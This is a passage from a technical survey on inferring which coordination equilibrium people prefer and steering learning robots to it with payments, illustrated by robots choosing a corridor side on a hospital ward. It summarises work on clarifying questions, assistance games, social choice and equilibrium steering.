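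*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) builds these trade-offs into an assistant called REVOIR. A language model proposes what the user might mean, predicts the answer to a possible question, and estimates how much better the assistant would do with that answer. On simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users to draw on. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. In a separate question-answering test where users could correct answers, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed fewer questions and corrections combined. Language models played the users in these tests, so the results don't show how well REVOIR predicts real people's answers.

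### Choosing the question

In the clips the ward manager approved, the robots kept left and slowed down, so either behavior could explain the approval. More clips of the same kind won't help tell the two explanations apart, but asking the manager to choose between a fast pass on the left and a slow pass on the right would, because each explanation predicts a different choice. Active preference learning is a method for finding such comparisons.

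*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts with a robot that has learned from a person's demonstrations. The robot scores a movement by features such as the distance from a laptop or a person, and has to learn how much weight to give each one. People can't attend to everything while they teach, so their demonstrations can be misleading about the features they neglected.

The robot first sorts the features, using an earlier method that detects neglected ones from statistical patterns in the demonstrations and a language model that filters out irrelevant ones. It then corrects its belief about the weights. It keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. Next, it asks the person to choose between the two movements with the highest expected information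 gain:

information gain = uncertainty about the weights now − expected uncertainty after the answer

The corrected belief is vague only about the neglected features, so this rule picks movements that differ in those features. The robot can also tell the person which features it is unsure about and ask them to concentrate on those.

In simulations of a robot arm carrying objects past obstacles, the corrected belief led to 13.0% more reward than standard active learning after five questions and 11.3% more after ten. The largest advantage was 30.8%, after four questions in one of the settings with two neglected features.

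Twelve people then tried four versions of the method, answering ten questions per version for each of two tasks. The corrected belief and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and each helped more when combined with the other. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer, but participants didn't significantly prefer the versions that had them. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the highlighted feature over the rest, and this weakness of the method also appeared in simulations. When one feature was neglected, explained questions helped at first and then made the learned reward worse, because the answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the others.

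Merker and colleagues told the participants what to aim for, such as keeping a mug upright and away from a laptop, and told the robot which feature the teaching had neglected. The study is therefore good evidence that well-chosen questions help people convey a goal they already have in mind, but it doesn't show that such questions help people who have never thought about the goal. The robot also needs a list of possible features, and it will never ask about patients' doors if "distance from patients' doors" isn't on the list.

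Information gain also doesn't measure how much the answer matters. If the robot has no idea whether the manager wants it to chime at corners, a decisive answer gains 1 bit. Asking about the side when the belief in Left is 0.73 gains only 0.84 bits, so the rule picks the chime question. But if the wrong chime setting loses 0.02, that answer is worth 0.01, while the answer about the side is worth 0.27. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' question-answering test, methods based on reducing uncertainty were nearly as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions with one of the language models.

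### When people know the robot is watching

A nurse who knows that a robot is tracking her movements might step left earlier than she needs to, to show it where she is going. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) models this as a game, now usually called an assistance game. A person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. Both know how likely each possible goal was at the start, and each sees what the other does. The robot's mistakes lower their shared reward, so both benefit when the person teaches the robot her goal.

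These games are hard to solve because the players have to plan for every belief the robot might form. Earlier experiments had around ten possible goals or fewer, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) works with about 10^400.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of assistance games that are easy to solve. In its example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks, and each will add one more, the person first. The person wants one of two shapes, which we'll call Wide and Tall. Wide needs both new blocks at the side, while Tall needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong block loses 1.

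The reasoning begins with a literal person, who ignores the robot. If this person wants Wide, they put their block at the side. If they want Tall, they choose the side or the top at random. A literal robot assumes that it is watching such a person. If its belief in Wide is b and it sees a block at the side, the belief rises to

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

With b = 0.2, the new belief is 0.33, so the robot puts its own block on top and builds Tall. If the person puts their block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that they want Tall. Whenever b is below one-third, a person who wants Wide can't get it, however consistently they act.

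A person who is teaching considers how the literal robot will respond. Suppose the robot chooses noisily, following the logit model with λ = 1. If the person places a block at the side, the robot makes the choice that suits Wide with probability 0.34. If the person places it on top, the robot makes the wrong choice for Tall with probability 0.12. A person who wants Tall therefore expects 1.32 points from the side and 1.76 from the top, and chooses the top. A person who wants Wide expects 0.68 from the side and −0.24 from the top, and chooses the side.

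The two goals now lead to different actions. A pragmatic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, infers the goal as soon as the person places the first block. Lazarski and Fisac prove that these two strategies form an optimal equilibrium whenever each goal has its own signal and sending that signal does not reduce the task reward.

The proof assumes that the person never makes a mistake. If the person teaching follows the logit model with λ = 0.2, placing a block at the side raises the pragmatic robot's belief in Wide from 0.2 to 0.71. With λ = 1, the belief rises to only 0.31, and the robot still builds Tall. Lazarski and Fisac tested the method by calculation, without human participants.

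### A signal needs a shared reading

Suppose the manager tells a robot which side to take by flashing a lamp once or twice. One flash could mean Left and two could mean Right, or the other way round. If she and the robot use the same code, each gets 1. If they use opposite codes, the robot always picks the wrong side and each gets 0. The payoffs are the same as in the corridor game, with codes in place of sides. The manager could send a message explaining her code, but the robot would need to know how to read that message too.

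People and robots can escape this regress if some actions make sense without a code. Putting a block at the side helps build Wide whether or not anyone is watching. Lazarski and Fisac compare the code that develops from such actions to a Schelling focal point, in which the literal person's behaviour makes one reading stand out. Stepping left in a corridor also works this way, because someone who wants to pass on the left has to go there anyway, whereas a lamp flash has no such natural meaning.

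An existing convention also ends the regress. The words "keep left" work because English speakers had already settled their meaning. Where no convention exists, one might form through repetition. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), a person and an assistant both adjust their strategies over many rounds, using their shared reward. For the lamp, the robot would have to find out after each round whether the manager was satisfied.

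Even when an action has a natural meaning, the robot has to know whether the person is teaching. The table shows the average score in the block game when 80% of people want Tall and the robot always takes the action it thinks best.

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| **Literal person** | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| **Teaching person** | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The pragmatic robot does worse with literal people because half of those who want Tall put their block at the side, which the robot takes as a sign that they want Wide. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) prove more generally that, in any game with a shared reward, mistaking a literal person for a teacher is at least as bad as mistaking a teacher for a literal person, and can be worse. The proof assumes that the robot responds as well as possible to the person it expects and that teaching doesn't lower the score with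 a literal robot.

They also used data from 60 people who moved through a grid in which each of three tile colours could be safe or dangerous. Some knew that a learner would be watching and that they would be paid for the learner's success. Even with these people, a literal robot inferred the safe colours slightly more accurately than a pragmatic one, though the difference wasn't significant. One reason is that the teaching model fit only 70% of them better than the literal model did. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, reports a similar danger in a game where a person signals which option a robot should choose. Treating actions purely as messages can give optimal results, but the results can be arbitrarily bad if the person and the robot use different codes.

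Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot gives people more control, even if its model of them is wrong. In the block game, the pragmatic robot is the only one that ever builds Wide when 80% of people want Tall. It also scores higher on average once more than half the people teach. It is therefore a reasonable choice for staff who see it every day and can learn how it responds, but a literal robot is safer for visitors who are seeing it for the first time.

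### When two people want different equilibria

Perfect communication doesn't help if people want different things. For example, a nurse might prefer that everyone keep left and a porter that everyone keep right, though both would rather follow the same rule than collide.

| | Porter keeps Left | Porter keeps Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Nurse keeps Left** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Nurse keeps Right** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

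Game theorists call this game the battle of the sexes. Both matching outcomes are equilibria, and neither payoff-dominates or risk-dominates the other. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each person takes their own favourite side two-thirds of the time. They then match in only 4 of 9 encounters and average 2/3 each, less than either would get by always giving in.

Alternating treats them equally. If everyone keeps left on odd dates and right on even dates, each averages 1.5. Nobody has to measure whose preference is stronger, but everyone has to know the date. A visitor who doesn't know the rule will bump into people.

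Bargaining can lead to the same result. John Nash's bargaining solution picks the plan with the largest product of the two people's gains over what they would get without an agreement. If both would get 0, they use each side half the time. But if the porter could take a service lift worth 1.5 to him, they keep right every day, because he has less to lose if they don't agree. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) defends a different kind of negotiation, in which everyone with a stake agrees on the standards a system should follow. On the ward, that would include the patients, who have little bargaining power.

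Voting works for larger groups, but the result depends on the voting rule. Suppose the staff have a third option, waiting in doorways to let others pass. Of 20 staff, 11 rank Left first, waiting second and Right third, while 9 rank waiting first, Right second and Left third. Left beats each alternative by 11 votes to 9, but a Bradley-Terry model fitted to everyone's comparisons gives waiting the highest reward. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that, with enough data, such a model ranks options by how often people prefer them to a randomly chosen alternative. Here that is 72.5% for waiting and 55% for Left. This is a version of the Borda count, which favours options that few people strongly object to. A designer who pools comparisons from the whole ward is therefore choosing a voting rule, perhaps without realising it.

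The system could also maximise the sum of people's payoffs, but this gives them a reason to exaggerate. Both sides give the nurse and the porter a total of 3, so the nurse could break the tie by claiming that Left is worth 20 to her. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) study a game in which people first show their preferences by choosing for themselves, and the robot then maximises the sum. People are less tempted to mislead the robot because they would have to accept a worse option while choosing for themselves. Fickinger and colleagues propose sharing control of the system with the people it serves, so that their actions both reveal their preferences and affect the outcome.

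A robot may not need to settle the disagreement, because it can wait to see which side each person takes and then match them. The nurse would pass it on the left and the porter on the right. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) defends a general version of this approach, in which the assistant tries to increase people's influence over what happens instead of inferring their goals. Matching is the best option on the ward when a robot meets one person at a time, but it doesn't help when the nurse and the porter meet each other, or when two robots pass with only patients nearby.

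### Preferences that change when someone asks

So far, we have assumed that people have a preference before the system asks. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that people often form preferences through interaction, and that a question can influence the answer. In one well-known experiment they cite, people judged a medical treatment more favourably when researchers described its results as survival rates instead of the equivalent death rates. The ward manager might likewise say "Left" if the system asks whether robots should stay away from patients' doors, and "Right" if it asks whether they should follow the staff's custom.

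Living with a choice can change preferences too. Kanwal and Tran report that choosing something is most likely to make people value it more when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. A manager who has never thought about which side the robots should use has no strong preference, so if she approves Right and the robots keep right for a year, she may come to prefer it. A system that scored its suggestions by her later approval would then get a good score whichever side it had suggested. Kanwal and Tran therefore want designers to govern how systems influence preferences, so that people endorse the changes on reflection and systems don't manipulate them.

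Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow standards that suit its social role, rather than target people's preferences. In their view, people build preferences out of reasons and values, some of which can't be measured on a single scale. A delivery robot, for instance, might have a duty to keep heavy loads away from patients, whichever side the manager prefers.

This is a good argument for limiting what a manager's preference can decide, but the preference still matters. A duty to protect patients selects Left on her ward, but in a corridor without doors it fits Left and Right equally well, and someone still has to choose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves accept learning rewards from people in narrow tasks where they are willing to compare their values on a single scale. Choosing a side for a delivery robot is often such a task.

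The designer can also test how settled a preference is by asking about it in different words and on different days. If the manager's answers change with the wording, she probably has no firm preference, and the system shouldn't act as if it had found one. If her answers agree, the system should still ask again occasionally. Suppose she has a 5% chance of switching sides each month, and asking her a question is a tenth as bad as spending a month on the wrong side. The system should then ask again once the chance that her last answer is out of date exceeds 10%. That chance is 9.5% after two months and 13.6% after three, so the system should ask after three months.

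Asking again doesn't show whether the robots caused the change. To find out, the designer could compare similar wards where the robots keep to different sides. If managers tend to end up preferring whichever side their robots use, the robots are probably shaping the preferences they were supposed to learn.

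## How does an inferred preference bring agents to the chosen equilibrium?

Suppose the system has concluded from the ward manager's answers that she wants the robots on the left. If the robots settled on the right long ago, a small bonus won't shift them. The designer then needs to steer them, which means changing the agents' incentives or information so that they reach a chosen equilibrium. Existing methods can do this under weak assumptions about how agents learn, but they take the target, or a formula for choosing it, as given.

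### Paying learners to switch

*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2026) studies a mediator that watches agents play the same game for T rounds and can pay them after each round. For a robot, a payment is a number added to its reward. The mediator knows the game and the target equilibrium. It doesn't know how the agents learn, only that their regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

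Regret is how much more an agent would have earned by sticking to the best single strategy, with payments included and everyone else's play unchanged. Suppose a robot earns one point whenever it keeps to the same side as its partner. If the partner kept left in 70 of 100 rounds and the robot earned 60 points, always keeping left would have earned it 70, so its regret is 10, or 0.1 per round. Many standard algorithms keep total regret to about √T after T rounds, which is 0.1 per round after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000. Low regret alone doesn't lead robots to keep left, because two robots that always keep right also have no regret.

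The mediator must make both the average payment per round and the directness gap shrink towards zero. The directness gap measures how far the outcomes over all rounds differ from the target's.

In a game where everyone moves once, the scheme works as follows. An agent that plays its part in the target equilibrium gets a small payment α if everyone else does too, and 1 + α if anyone doesn't. An agent that doesn't play its part gets nothing. With (Left, Left) as the target, the corridor game becomes:

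| | Other keeps Left | Other keeps Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep Left** | 1 + α, 1 + α | 1 + α, 0 |
| **Keep Right** | 0, 1 + α | 1, 1 |

Keeping left is now worth 1 + α whatever the other robot does, while keeping right is worth at most 1, so (Right, Right) is no longer an equilibrium, however small α is. The large payment protects a robot whose partner hasn't switched yet, and neither robot collects it once both keep left. A plain bonus for keeping left would also have to exceed 1 to rule out (Right, Right), but the designer would have to keep paying it indefinitely, even after both robots had switched.

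Like a bonus above 1, the insurance has the drawback that a robot would rather bump on the left than pass on the right. The designer would have to switch the scheme off when a robot meets a person, because the person receives no payments and may not move over.

### Why the total has to grow

Every time a robot keeps right, its regret rises by at least α. A larger α therefore leaves room for fewer mistakes, but it also costs more in each round that goes well. Zhang and colleagues balance the two by setting α = √ε, where

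ε = 4nR(T)/T

for n agents whose regret after T rounds is at most R(T). The average payment to each agent and the directness gap are then both at most 2√ε. If regret grows like √T, this limit shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds.

For two robots with R(T) = √T, the limit falls to 0.1 after about 10 million encounters. Both robots then keep left at least 95% of the time, averaged over all the rounds. A simulator can run that many encounters, but a ward with 1,000 a day would need 28 years. The bound is probably very loose, since the paper does not optimise its constants.

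The average payment shrinks, but the total grows without limit. Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed total is enough for every set of low-regret learners. Suppose the mediator has a budget of 20 and the robots keep right. To stop (Right, Right) from being an equilibrium, it must offer at least one robot more than 1 for going left alone. That robot could take the money and go back to the right in the next round. After fewer than 20 such rounds the budget is gone, and the robots keep right from then on. Their regret from those rounds is a fixed amount, so their average regret still falls to zero.

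This is a worst case. Robots that learn gradually from past rewards would stay on the left once both had moved there, because (Left, Left) is an equilibrium even without payments. A fixed budget could be enough for them, but a mediator that knows only that regret is low can't assume it will be.

### Longer games and experiments

In a game with several moves, the mediator may see only what happened and not what the agents would have done in situations that never arose. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in this case, no fixed cap on individual payments works for every game. In their example, a stag hunt, everyone currently hunts hare. The mediator could pay a hunter for choosing stag in a common situation, but it would have to keep paying after everyone had switched. It could instead pay only in a situation that arises when others still hunt hare, but the game reaches that situation so rarely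 that the payment would have to be huge. Steering becomes possible again if the cap can grow with the number of rounds, T. The average payment then shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as many rounds.

A mediator that can also give advice, for instance on a screen that shows "Left" or "Right", has more equilibria to choose from, because payments alone can't always steer agents to one that involves randomising.

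The experiments used four small games: three-player Kuhn poker, a smuggling game, Battleship and a ride-sharing game. The learners used CFR+, a standard algorithm for games like poker, and the mediator began steering them after ten rounds without payments. The mediator moved them towards the best equilibrium in every game, and in most cases they reached it exactly with a small cap on payments. Higher caps made the steering faster but cost more. The researchers kept the cap constant and adjusted α over time because the theorem's settings are extreme. The experiments are therefore good evidence for a practical version of the method, but they don't test the proven rates.

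Each time, a formula defined the target as the equilibrium with the highest total payoff or, in poker, the one best for the first player. These formulas, like payoff dominance, would not distinguish Left from Right in the corridor.

### Learning the payoffs along the way

The discussion so far assumes that the mediator knows every agent's payoffs. Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, drop that assumption and have the mediator learn the payoffs through test payments.

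Suppose the mediator wants to know how much worse Right is than Left for robot 1 when robot 2 keeps left. It pays robot 2 an extra 2 for keeping left, so robot 2 does so nearly all the time. It then offers robot 1 a payment of 0.25 for keeping right in one batch of rounds and 0.75 in another. Robot 1 keeps right in at most a quarter of the rounds in each batch. Allowing for the robots' learning errors, the mediator concludes that Right is at least 0.70 worse. Two more batches, with payments of 0.775 and 0.925, raise this lower bound to 0.91, compared with a true difference of 1.

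The tests need many rounds because the robots are still learning during each batch. If each robot's regret over N rounds is at most √N, the paper's formula requires 9,216 rounds for each of the first two batches and 102,400 for each of the next two. Learning every such difference in the corridor to within 0.1 takes about 1.8 million rounds. Longer games need far more rounds, because the method runs tests for each combination of the agents' complete plans. If the ten kinds of encounter on the ward form a single game, each robot has 1,024 plans, and two robots have over a million combinations.

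Once the mediator has learned the payoffs, it computes a target and steers the agents towards it in the same run. The target is an extensive-form correlated equilibrium, a joint plan in which the mediator privately tells each agent what to do as each decision comes up, and no agent gains by disobeying. Yorulmaz and Başar prove that, with high probability, the directness gap shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/4) and the average payment in proportion to T^(−1/8). The mediator's shortfall from the best value it could achieve also shrinks like T^(−1/4).

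The proof assumes that agents keep a separate memory for each batch of tests and start afresh when the mediator announces a new batch. A designer can program robots to do this, but human agents, such as nurses, will remember offers from earlier batches.

### Whose preference picks the target?

Test payments can't show which equilibrium the agents themselves prefer. Like watching the nurses, they don't reveal any payoff that depends only on the others' actions. Yorulmaz and Başar acknowledge this limit, which doesn't affect their method because such payoffs don't change which plans are equilibria. But even after 1.8 million rounds of paid tests, the mediator can't tell whether the agents would all be happier on the right.

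Learning the agents' payoffs doesn't reveal which equilibrium the ward manager prefers, because she isn't one of the agents. The designer gives the mediator an objective at the start, a function that assigns each outcome a value from 0 to 1, and the mediator uses it to choose its target. If the objective counts safe passes, both sides get the same value and the method can return either.

An inferred preference could be used here, with a reward model fitted to the manager's comparisons as the objective. The designer would still have to handle uncertainty separately. If Left gets a value of 0.51 and Right 0.49 because those are the estimated probabilities that the manager wants each one, the method steers every robot left as firmly as if the manager's preference were certain.

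### Reward machines and risk attitudes

Payments can also depend on what happened earlier. Najib and Perelli (2024), in *Synthesis of Reward Machines for Multi-Agent Equilibrium Design*, use a reward machine, a small program with limited memory that pays agents based on the current situation and the history. For the nurse and the porter, who prefer opposite sides, such a machine could record which side they used last time and pay them only for switching, which a fixed payment for each side can't do.

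The designer again supplies the goal, as a score for each state of the game, and the machine's payments count against it. Najib and Perelli distinguish two ways to improve the result. Weak improvement raises the designer's score at the best equilibrium, optimistically assuming that agents will choose it, while strong improvement raises the score at the worst equilibrium. If the manager values a safe pass at 1.3 on the left and 1 on the right, the best equilibrium already gives her 1.3, so weak improvement can't help. She needs strong improvement because the robots have no reason of their own to choose that equilibrium. Deciding whether a suitable machine exists is NP-hard or coNP-hard, depending on the version of the problem, so no algorithm is likely to be fast on every large game.

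A designer who builds the agents could change how they respond to risk without changing the payoffs. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang, 2026) analyses a population in which each agent chooses A or B and meets the others at random. Two agents who choose A get 4 each, and two who choose B get 2 each. In a mixed pair, the agent who chooses A gets 0 and the one who chooses B gets 3. A risk-neutral agent prefers A only when more than two-thirds of the population choose it, while a strongly risk-seeking agent prefers A when only about 2% choose it.

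The agents revise their choices one at a time and occasionally make mistakes. If all 100 are risk-neutral, they end up at B in the long run, as mistakes become rare. Making 34 of them strongly risk-seeking is enough to bring everyone to A. Changing 33 or fewer doesn't guarantee this, however risk-seeking they become. If the original agents stay unchanged, 51 risk-seeking newcomers are needed to bring everyone to A.

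Modifying too few agents can lower the average payoff. With 30 modified agents, those 30 choose A and the other 70 choose B, and the average payoff is 1.97, compared with 2 before the change. These are theoretical results about the long run, and Mohammadi and colleagues don't say how long the agents take to reach these outcomes.

Changing agents' attitudes to risk can't steer them to a particular side of the corridor. Left and Right offer the same reward for a match and the same loss for a mismatch, so an agent prefers whichever side more than half the others use, whatever its attitude to risk. The method helps only when one equilibrium already gives the agents a higher reward.

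### The replacement, step by step

These parts can be put together into a procedure that does the work of the hand-written preference reward. On the ward, it might go like this:

1. **Gather data.** The system records encounters to learn which ways of passing work, and asks the manager to compare clips of a left pass and a right pass.
2. **Form a belief.** It starts at 0.5 for each side. If the manager's answers are correct 80% of the time, two independent answers in favour of Left raise its belief in Left to 0.94.
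3. **Choose a target or ask.** Choosing Left now has a 6% chance of being wrong. If a wrong choice would lose 1 in total and another question costs 0.1, the system chooses Left.
4. **Convert the target into payments.** It calculates payments from the task rewards and the target, as in the corridor table above.
5. **Steer.** The robots train with these payments in simulation until they reliably keep left.
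6. **Check.** The manager watches the robots pass on the left, sees a clip of them passing on the right for comparison, and says which she wants.

With this payment scheme, the system only needs to know which equilibrium the manager prefers. The strength of that preference, which comparisons measure poorly, doesn't affect the payments, because the payments only have to outweigh the task rewards while the robots are switching.

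That holds only if the behavior she wants is an equilibrium. Suppose she also wants the robots to slow down near doors, and each robot gains 0.2 by not slowing down. The system then has to pay each robot at least 0.2 for as long as it runs, and it needs information about whether slowing down is worth that much to her. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2004 result by Monderer and Tennenholtz that only Nash equilibria can eventually be maintained without payments.

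Several studies have tested parts of this procedure together, but each used something else in place of a person's own preference between equilibria.

| Parts tested together | Study | What stood in for the person's preference |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings, then training | Lerer and Peysakhovich; Cornelisse and colleagues | What artificial partners or human drivers already did |
| Comparisons, then training a team | Bui and colleagues; Mu and colleagues | Judgements by programs or a language model |
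| An instruction, then training, then play with people | Hu and Sadigh | Instructions the researchers wrote |
| Questions, then a learned reward | Merker and colleagues | Goals the researchers gave participants |
| Learning payoffs, then steering | Yorulmaz and Başar | An objective given to the mediator |

None of these studies tests the whole process of inferring which equilibrium a person wants, steering several learning agents to it, and then asking the person whether it was the right one. The connection between steps 3 and 4, where an uncertain belief becomes a fixed target, is untested. The steering guarantees for a given target assume that it does not change. A system that changed its target whenever its belief crossed 0.5 could keep restarting the insurance payments, and the robots would collide each time they switched.

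### How a wrong target hides itself

Suppose the manager wants the robots on the right, but the system has a belief of 0.6 in Left, acts on it too early and steers them to the left. The robots never bump, their regret is close to zero, payments have almost stopped and the directness gap is tiny. These results look perfect, but they only measure how well the robots reached the target, so they can't show that the target was wrong.

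The robots' behaviour can also make the system overconfident. Suppose it keeps updating its belief from movements in the corridor, and treats each left move like one of the nurse's drifts. Ten left moves raise the belief from 0.6 to 0.99996, but they are not evidence of what the manager wants, because the system paid the robots to go left and they would have done so whichever side she preferred.

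This also removes the best chance of correction. A question to the manager would have been well worth asking at a belief of 0.6, but no question seems worth asking once the belief reaches 0.99996.

To calculate the belief correctly, the system has to account for its own payments when it works out how likely each observation was under each hypothesis. The robots' left moves are then equally likely under both hypotheses, and the belief stays at 0.6. This correction is easy for the robots, because the system has a record of their payments, but harder for people who adapt to the robots. If 60% of a nurse's encounters are with robots that keep left and the rest are with colleagues who keep right, Left gives her an average of 0.6 per encounter and Right gives her 0.4. She does better by keeping left with everyone, and her colleagues may follow. Next year's recordings would then show people on the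 ward keeping left, and another system that learns from those recordings could mistake this for a human custom that predates the robots.

Switching off the payments wouldn't reveal the mistake either. (Left, Left) is an equilibrium, so the robots would stay on the left whether or not the manager wanted them to.

The designer therefore needs evidence that steering hasn't produced. The system can ask the manager questions on a fixed schedule, however confident it is, and show her robots passing on the left and on the right each time. Once the robots all keep left, there are no new clips of them passing on the right, so the system has to simulate these or keep old ones. The designer can also steer the robots to the right in a few randomly chosen corridors, so that the manager can compare the two arrangements in use. Staff behaviour in those corridors would mostly show that people adapt to the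 robots, but the manager's choice between the arrangements would be new evidence about what she wants.
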